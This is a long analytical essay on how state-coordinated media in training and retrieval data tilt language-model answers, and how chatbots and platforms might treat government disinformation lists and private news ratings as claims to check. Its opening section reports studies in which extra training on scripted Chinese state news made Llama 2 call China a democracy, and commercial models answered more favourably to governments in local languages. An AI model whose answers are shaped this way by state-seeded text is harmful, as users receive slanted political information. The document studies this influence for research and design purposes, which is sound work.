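Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated articles. They took 20-word phrases typical of those articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

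To test whether this kind of text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers about the Chinese government were more favourable than the original model's. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, so training on more Chinese does not fully explain the change.

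In the next two studies, the researchers returned to commercial models. They put political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into the same language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When language models judged the answers to the political questions, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping or the Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

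The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The researchers asked about each country in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

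Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each finding could have a more innocent explanation, and that nobody can compare today's commercial models with versions trained without state media. The country comparison is only a correlation. The studies also measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is true. English answers could be too harsh on some governments, though the pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish as the comparison. I think the evidence is strong that state media shift the answers, but it doesn't show which language's answers are closest to the truth.

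The paper tested old models, but Messing, a co-author, repeated parts of the work on current ones and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, pro-government answers were more common where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89), and the newer models had memorised much more state text. Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, which fits the uniformity that Reporters Without Borders found.

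The supply of text is also changing in favour of governments. Li and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from large web collections that developers use for training. In the English collection, controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked the crawlers that collect web pages. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change matters less for a general question in English than the 93% suggests. It matters much more in small languages such as Uyghur, where state media supplied 17.8% of all pages and more than half of those came from controlled outlets.

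Search doesn't remove the problem. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as the retrieved text for questions about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found signs that AI systems favour a country's state-controlled outlets as sources when people ask in its language.

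A model built without a list therefore still has a lean, and the governments that publish the most free text strongly influence that lean. The developer's choices also matter. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that a model's region of origin affects its answers through its training data, supported languages and moderation policies.

None of this makes an adversary's disinformation list the right correction. Such a list would do nothing about state-scripted text that has spread to ordinary websites. If its makers watch only Russia, it would also do nothing about the tilt in Turkmen or Vietnamese answers. State Media Monitor comes closer to equal treatment because its researchers rate broadcasters in every country on the same scale, and they downgraded the American broadcaster when their assessment of its independence changed. But it rates who controls an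 outlet, and a controlled outlet can still report the truth.

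## How can a system use a list without taking it as true?

A system can store each listing as a record of a government's judgement and treat it as a reason to check the claim. It then tells the user who listed the claim and what the evidence shows. This weak reliance takes more work than a blocklist, mainly in deciding what to store and when to look at it.

### What to store

Researchers who build datasets from EUvsDisinfo usually keep the article and a label. A system that relies only weakly on a list also needs to know who issued it, when, what was listed, the stated reason, the evidence and any later correction. The table gives these details for two EUvsDisinfo entries.

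| Field | Entry on *De Gelderlander* | Entry on the sale of children |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The EU's East StratCom Task Force | The EU's East StratCom Task Force |
| Date | 2015 or 2016 | 15 July 2025 |
| Object | One newspaper article about a press conference | A story on a German-language Pravda site |
| Stated reason | The paper repeated Russian disinformation uncritically | The story resembles earlier ones, and its publishers offer no evidence |
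| Evidence | The article | The article, an archived copy, arrest warrants from the International Criminal Court and other sources |
| Correction | Withdrawn on 8 March 2018 | None known |

The object is the easiest field to get wrong. If a developer copied the label from the *De Gelderlander* article onto the newspaper, the system would treat everything the paper prints as unreliable, and if they copied it onto the press conference, the system would treat that event as invented. In an outlet list, the object is usually the organisation behind a site, not any particular article there.

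A system can use the issuer's stated reason to decide what to check. If the issuer wrote that a story has no evidence, the system can search for evidence. If the issuer wrote that an outlet distorted an interview, the system can find the interview. The task force's complaint that the TPO article seemed meant to make Ukraine look bad gives the system nothing to check, so the complaint should have almost no effect on an answer.

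### From a match to an answer

The process starts when a user's question or a retrieved page matches a stored entry. Software can match web addresses exactly, but it has to match claims by similarity of meaning, which is less reliable. For example, the question of whether Budanov wanted a ceasefire before 2026 closely resembles the entry about RT's headline, but the answer is yes, and the task force objected only to the wording. The system therefore needs to write down exactly what the user is asking before comparing it with anything.

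The system should look for other evidence before it gives the model the listing. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested preferred information with any named source to the same kind of information without one. They didn't test disinformation lists, but a ministry's name in the input would probably make a model favor the listing in the same way. If the model first drafts an answer from the other evidence, a developer can see how much the listing changes it.

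The check should favour original material, such as recordings, court findings and documents, and count independent origins instead of pages, since repetition easily sways models. It should also confirm that each source supports the sentence that cites it. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about one in nine factual claims. Mike Caulfield told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually gives a better answer, so a second pass seems worthwhile.

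Finally, the system compares what it found with the issuer's stated reason and writes the answer. Chatbots can already do something like this without a list. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data, which tells a user more than the word "false" would.

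Because an entry can only start a check, a developer can store lists from governments they would never trust. An article that the Russian Foreign Ministry has stamped "fake" would get the same check as one that the EU has listed. This meets the consistency test, which is hard to do by trusting only selected governments. Still, a government could list thousands of accurate articles to slow down answers or fill them with official objections. To limit this, the system should mention a designation only when it helps to answer the question, and run fewer checks for issuers whose entries are repeatedly wrong.

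### Two questions, four designs

Nobody has published a comparison of these designs, so the results below are predictions. Suppose a user asks whether the Russian maker of the Buk missile said that the missile that hit flight MH17 came from Ukrainian-held territory. The chatbot's developer has an old copy of EUvsDisinfo, which still lists the *De Gelderlander* article. The article accurately reported the company's claim, which was false.

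A chatbot that ignores the list will find coverage of the press conference and answer correctly. A chatbot that blocks every site in the database will also answer correctly, because other newspapers carried the story, but it will lose a regional newspaper's coverage of every other subject. A chatbot that repeats the list's verdict as fact will say that the report is disinformation, and the user will wrongly conclude that the company never said it. A chatbot that attributes claims and checks them can answer that the company did say it, that investigators traced the missile to Russia, and that a Dutch court found that it was launched from separatist-held territory. It doesn't need to mention the listing unless the user asks about the newspaper.

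Suppose a user asks in German whether people close to President Zelenskyy are selling Ukrainian children abroad. A chatbot that ignores the list might find mostly Pravda pages and present the story as a report that others dispute. Blocking the Pravda site removes the listed copy but not copies elsewhere. A chatbot that states the list's verdict as fact gives the right answer immediately, but without reasons. A chatbot that attributes the verdict and checks it would say that it found no evidence for the story, that the EU's diplomatic service has listed it for the same reason, and that the arrest warrants on record concern Russia's removal of Ukrainian children.

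| Design | Accurate report of the company's press conference | Fabricated story about the sale of children |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the list | Right | Uncertain; depends on what the search returns |
| Block the source | Right, but loses a regional newspaper | Probably right, unless an unlisted site has a copy |
| Assert the verdict | Wrong | Right and fast, but without reasons |
| Attribute and check | Right, and explains that the company's claim was false | Right, with reasons, but slower |

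For the fabricated story, asserting the verdict does nearly as well as checking it and takes much less effort. A developer could defend doing this if they knew that users asked only about such stories. But both kinds of entry carry the same label, so the system has to read the reason and the evidence to tell them apart, which is already much of the work of a check.

### Moderation

If a social media platform removes posts because of a list, a mistake can wrongly take down somebody's post. The platform can reasonably use a listing to send a post to a human reviewer when the post itself makes the listed claim, is spreading quickly, and would do real harm if false. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) suggest something similar for ratings of news sites. They would use software to prioritize sites that are both popular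 and low in quality, so that more of their content reaches human fact-checkers.

A listing should not remove a post by itself, because on contested subjects most matches may be accurate. In the invented example of reports about corruption in an allied army, a list contained 120 false claims and 485 true ones. If each claim were one post, automatic removal would delete all 605. Reviewers who judged correctly nine times out of ten would remove 108 of the false posts and about 49 of the accurate ones. At five minutes a post, the review would take about 50 hours, which is worth spending to keep more than 430 accurate posts up.

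Software that matches posts by meaning also picks up people who quote a story to debunk or mock it. A fact-checker's post about the sale of children would match the same entry as the original. The reviewer has to decide who is making the claim, which the task force failed to do with *De Gelderlander*. The reviewer should read the post before reading the list entry.

A fast-moving story may do its damage before anyone reviews it. A platform could stop recommending a matched post for a day while it waits for a reviewer, and lift the restriction automatically if nobody reviews the post in that time. The author still loses some readers, but the restriction is reversible. Once a person has confirmed that a video is a forgery, like the one with the logo of *Le Point*, software can remove identical copies because it is applying that person's decision.

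### Updates, expiry and appeal

A downloaded copy of a list slowly goes out of date. Anyone who copied EUvsDisinfo in 2017 would still have all three Dutch articles unless they had gone back to check. The system should therefore refresh its records often and mark withdrawn entries as withdrawn instead of deleting them. If it deleted them and a search later turned up an old news report of the listing, the system would have no record that the issuer had withdrawn it.

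A correction is easy to apply when the system reads its records as it answers. It is much harder after a developer has trained a classifier on the list, because the wrong label has already affected the model and the developer may have to retrain it. This is a practical reason not to use even accurate lists as training labels.

Entries also need different lifetimes. Outlets change owners and editors, so an outlet listing should lapse after, say, a year unless someone confirms it. A verdict on a past event can stay, but an entry whose stated reason is a lack of evidence needs rechecking, because evidence may have appeared since.

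NewsGuard's review process is a useful model for appeals. According to *MurkySky* (2025), a paper about a tool that tracks unreliable news on the social network Bluesky, NewsGuard's journalists rate each outlet on nine criteria and contact its editors if it fails any of them. Senior editors then check the rating. An AI developer can't make a government do this, but it can give outlets and authors a way to complain about how its own system uses a listing. The developer could then correct its system's answers without waiting for the issuer to correct the list, which took weeks and a lawsuit in the Dutch case.

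### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, comes closest to a published rule on government lists. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence in a claim to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Repeating a list's verdict only because a government issued it would break that rule. An official finding can still be good evidence, so the rule doesn't require Claude to distrust governments.

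Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, so Claude shouldn't just say that "sources differ" when the evidence is clear. Anthropic also lets companies that build products on Claude tell it to decline certain questions, but not to give users false information that could deceive them. Such a company could apparently have Claude avoid the subject of Ukraine, but couldn't have it present a ministry's mistake as fact.

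Anthropic doesn't publish how Claude should rank particular sources. The constitution mentions guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability as an example of the more specific rules the company may write, and says it may train on some of those rules without publishing them widely. So outsiders can't rule out that a government list plays some part.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The passage OpenAI pointed out to NPR tells the model to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. It doesn't specify who counts as reliable, so a developer could follow it and still defer to a government list. Scientific support also helps little with questions such as who shelled a monastery.

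OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how the company's models behave. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But it notes that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product. A blocklist in the search software would therefore seem to fall outside the Spec, although it could shape an answer as much as any system message.

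Chatbots don't always meet these standards. In NPR's test, about a quarter of their answers didn't fully debunk the false narrative.

### Do independent ratings agree?

A developer who doesn't want to depend on governments could use ratings from private organisations. These might disagree as much as the fake news lists that Bozarth, Saraf and Budak compared, though Lin and colleagues attribute that disagreement to counting how many sites the lists share. A site may be missing from a list only because the compilers never looked at it, so comparing scores is a fairer test.

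Researchers collected ratings of 11,520 websites from six sources, including NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and a group of professional fact-checkers. The correlation between pairs of sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sources' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The raters mostly agreed on which sites were better than others, even though they used different criteria.

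The raters agreed much less on where to set a cut-off. NewsGuard treats a site scoring below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 as failing basic standards. The same cut-off would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated. Part of the gap arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites, but a developer who turned either set of scores into a blocklist would have little guidance on which cut-off to choose.

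Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score per site, using a statistical method that finds what the ratings have in common and estimates the missing ones. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars, an American conspiracy site, 0.05. Combining the ratings reduces the effect of any single rater's quirks but not of a bias that all the raters share. NewsGuard doesn't allow others to publish combined scores that include its ratings, so Lin and colleagues left its ratings out. The other five sources supplied fewer than 10,000 ratings in total, which is less than one per scored site, so the score of an obscure site may rest largely on estimates.

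Researchers have already begun to treat this combined score the way others treat EUvsDisinfo. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses it as "ground truth" for a classifier, calling sites below 0.33 unreliable and those between 0.33 and 0.66 questionable. Private labels have the same limits as government ones. Lin and colleagues note that poor sites often reprint accurate articles from agencies such as the Associated Press. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which used the same scores to study search results, warns that unreliable sites can publish accurate pages and reliable sites can publish inaccurate ones.

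Outlet ratings would still have helped with the Dutch errors, because a good score for *De Gelderlander*, a regional newspaper, would have been a reason to check its entry again. The ratings would not have helped with the forged *Le Point* video, which relied on a real magazine's reputation.

### NewsGuard and its critics

The strongest research on a single private rater concerns NewsGuard. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) found that its ratings and its choice of outlets had been fairly stable since 2022, in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. They studied more than 11,000 sources in nine countries and checked by hand whether the database missed important sites, according to *NewsGuard* (2025), a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the researchers work. The database missed almost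 no sites with substantial traffic, and those it did miss had no consistent political leaning.

NewsGuard gave American outlets an average of 57 points out of 100, compared with 77 for German ones, and right-leaning American outlets scored lowest. Lühring and her colleagues think it unlikely that bias explains this, because many small partisan sites don't publish corrections or say who owns them, both of which NewsGuard measures. That is a reasonable defence of how NewsGuard applies its criteria, but a critic could accept all of the findings and still object to the criteria on the grounds that a site can be accurate without saying who owns it.

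The researchers mainly warn against reducing the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Fox News had 57 points in the data that Lin and colleagues used, three below the cutoff, so a small increase would have moved one of America's largest news outlets into the "trustworthy" group. Coverage is also uneven. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on X, found genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the most widely shared sites that NewsGuard had not rated.

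NewsGuard is independent of governments, but they can still act against it. By February 2026 it was suing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, over an investigation of the company and a merger settlement in the advertising industry, where NewsGuard sells its ratings. *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), from Techdirt, a technology news site that openly takes NewsGuard's side, traces the dispute to a complaint by the conservative channel Newsmax about its NewsGuard score. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, appeals court judges in Washington questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and settlement had done.

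Like NewsGuard, other raters scored Newsmax poorly. In the data Lin and colleagues collected, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes gave the channel about 0.5 out of 1, and professional fact-checkers gave it 0.14. The FTC's motives are harder to judge. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked its investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding "retaliatory animus" behind it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The ruling makes NewsGuard's complaint more plausible but doesn't prove it.

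The FTC may also come to judge AI answers. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a draft policy statement about the accuracy of AI. In a post collected under Techdirt's *unfair and deceptive*, FTC critic Mike Masnick argues that the agency wants to punish systems for answers it considers "woke". A developer who switched from government lists to private ratings to escape political pressure might therefore still face it over the system's answers. Private ratings need the same stored record as a government listing, so the developer can see when a score changed and what reason the rater gave.

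### Fact-checkers and the models themselves

Professional fact-checkers come closest to what a chatbot needs, because they judge particular claims and publish their evidence. But Lin and colleagues note that fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post, and call checking every item extremely slow and expensive. A fact-check is therefore excellent evidence when it exists, but a missing one is almost no evidence either way. EUvsDisinfo has the same limit. Using it alongside fact-checks gives wider coverage, as long as the system detects when one has copied the other.

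A model could also judge sources for itself. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites to three models from Google, OpenAI and Meta and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated a third of those unreliable. The original sample was half reliable and half unreliable, which makes a model that flags too many sites look more accurate than it would if most sites were reliable. If 900 of every 1,000 sites users came across were reliable, GPT-4o mini would wrongly flag about 300 of them. Even if it caught all 100 unreliable sites, three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

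Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models also marked right-leaning ones as unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When the models picked out the words on a homepage that had decided their rating, "Trump" and "deep state" were among the most common for unreliable sites. The models may have been reacting to political vocabulary, much as the classifier trained on Russian newspapers reacted to "special operation".

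These models are several generations old, and newer ones that can search probably do better. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports a study by Yang and Menczer in which an earlier ChatGPT's ratings of outlets correlated only moderately (0.54) with experts' ratings. Newer models may also have been trained on the raters' published verdicts, in which case their agreement with the raters would add little independent support.

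A model's rating of a source can also differ from how it uses that source. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers favored one source and the choices favored the other. A developer who wants to know how much weight a chatbot gives a ministry should therefore change the source in its input and see whether the answer changes, rather than ask the chatbot.

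### What checking costs

Checking takes extra searches and a second reading, so the answer arrives later and costs more to produce. This affects only questions that match an entry, and if such questions are rare, the average user won't notice. But during a war, when several governments are listing stories about the same events, a large share of questions about the fighting could match an entry.

Checking can also make answers vaguer. A chatbot that has to report every designation may tell users only that the EU calls a story false and Russia calls it true. After Bucha, that would have been a bad answer, even with its sources carefully named. When the check settles the question, the answer should open with the result and mention the designation later or not at all. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France did the opposite.

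The hardest cases are data voids, where there is little or no independent information to check a claim against. On the day the story about the purchase of Friedrich Merz's "doomsday plane" appeared, a search could have found the fake site and little else. If a government had listed the story that morning, the entry might have been the only warning available, and a system that required independent support would have ignored its best evidence. A sensible system would use the listing and identify it as the only assessment so far. It would tell the user that no other outlet has reported the purchase, the site is a day old, and the agency considers the story invented.

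The lack of news reports helps in that case because German newspapers would almost certainly have reported a chancellor buying a Boeing 747. It helps much less with a claim about a village on the front line that no reporter can reach. If the government on one side lists the other side's account as disinformation, the chatbot has two interested parties and no way to choose between them. It should then tell the user that no independent source has confirmed either account, and return to the question when one has.
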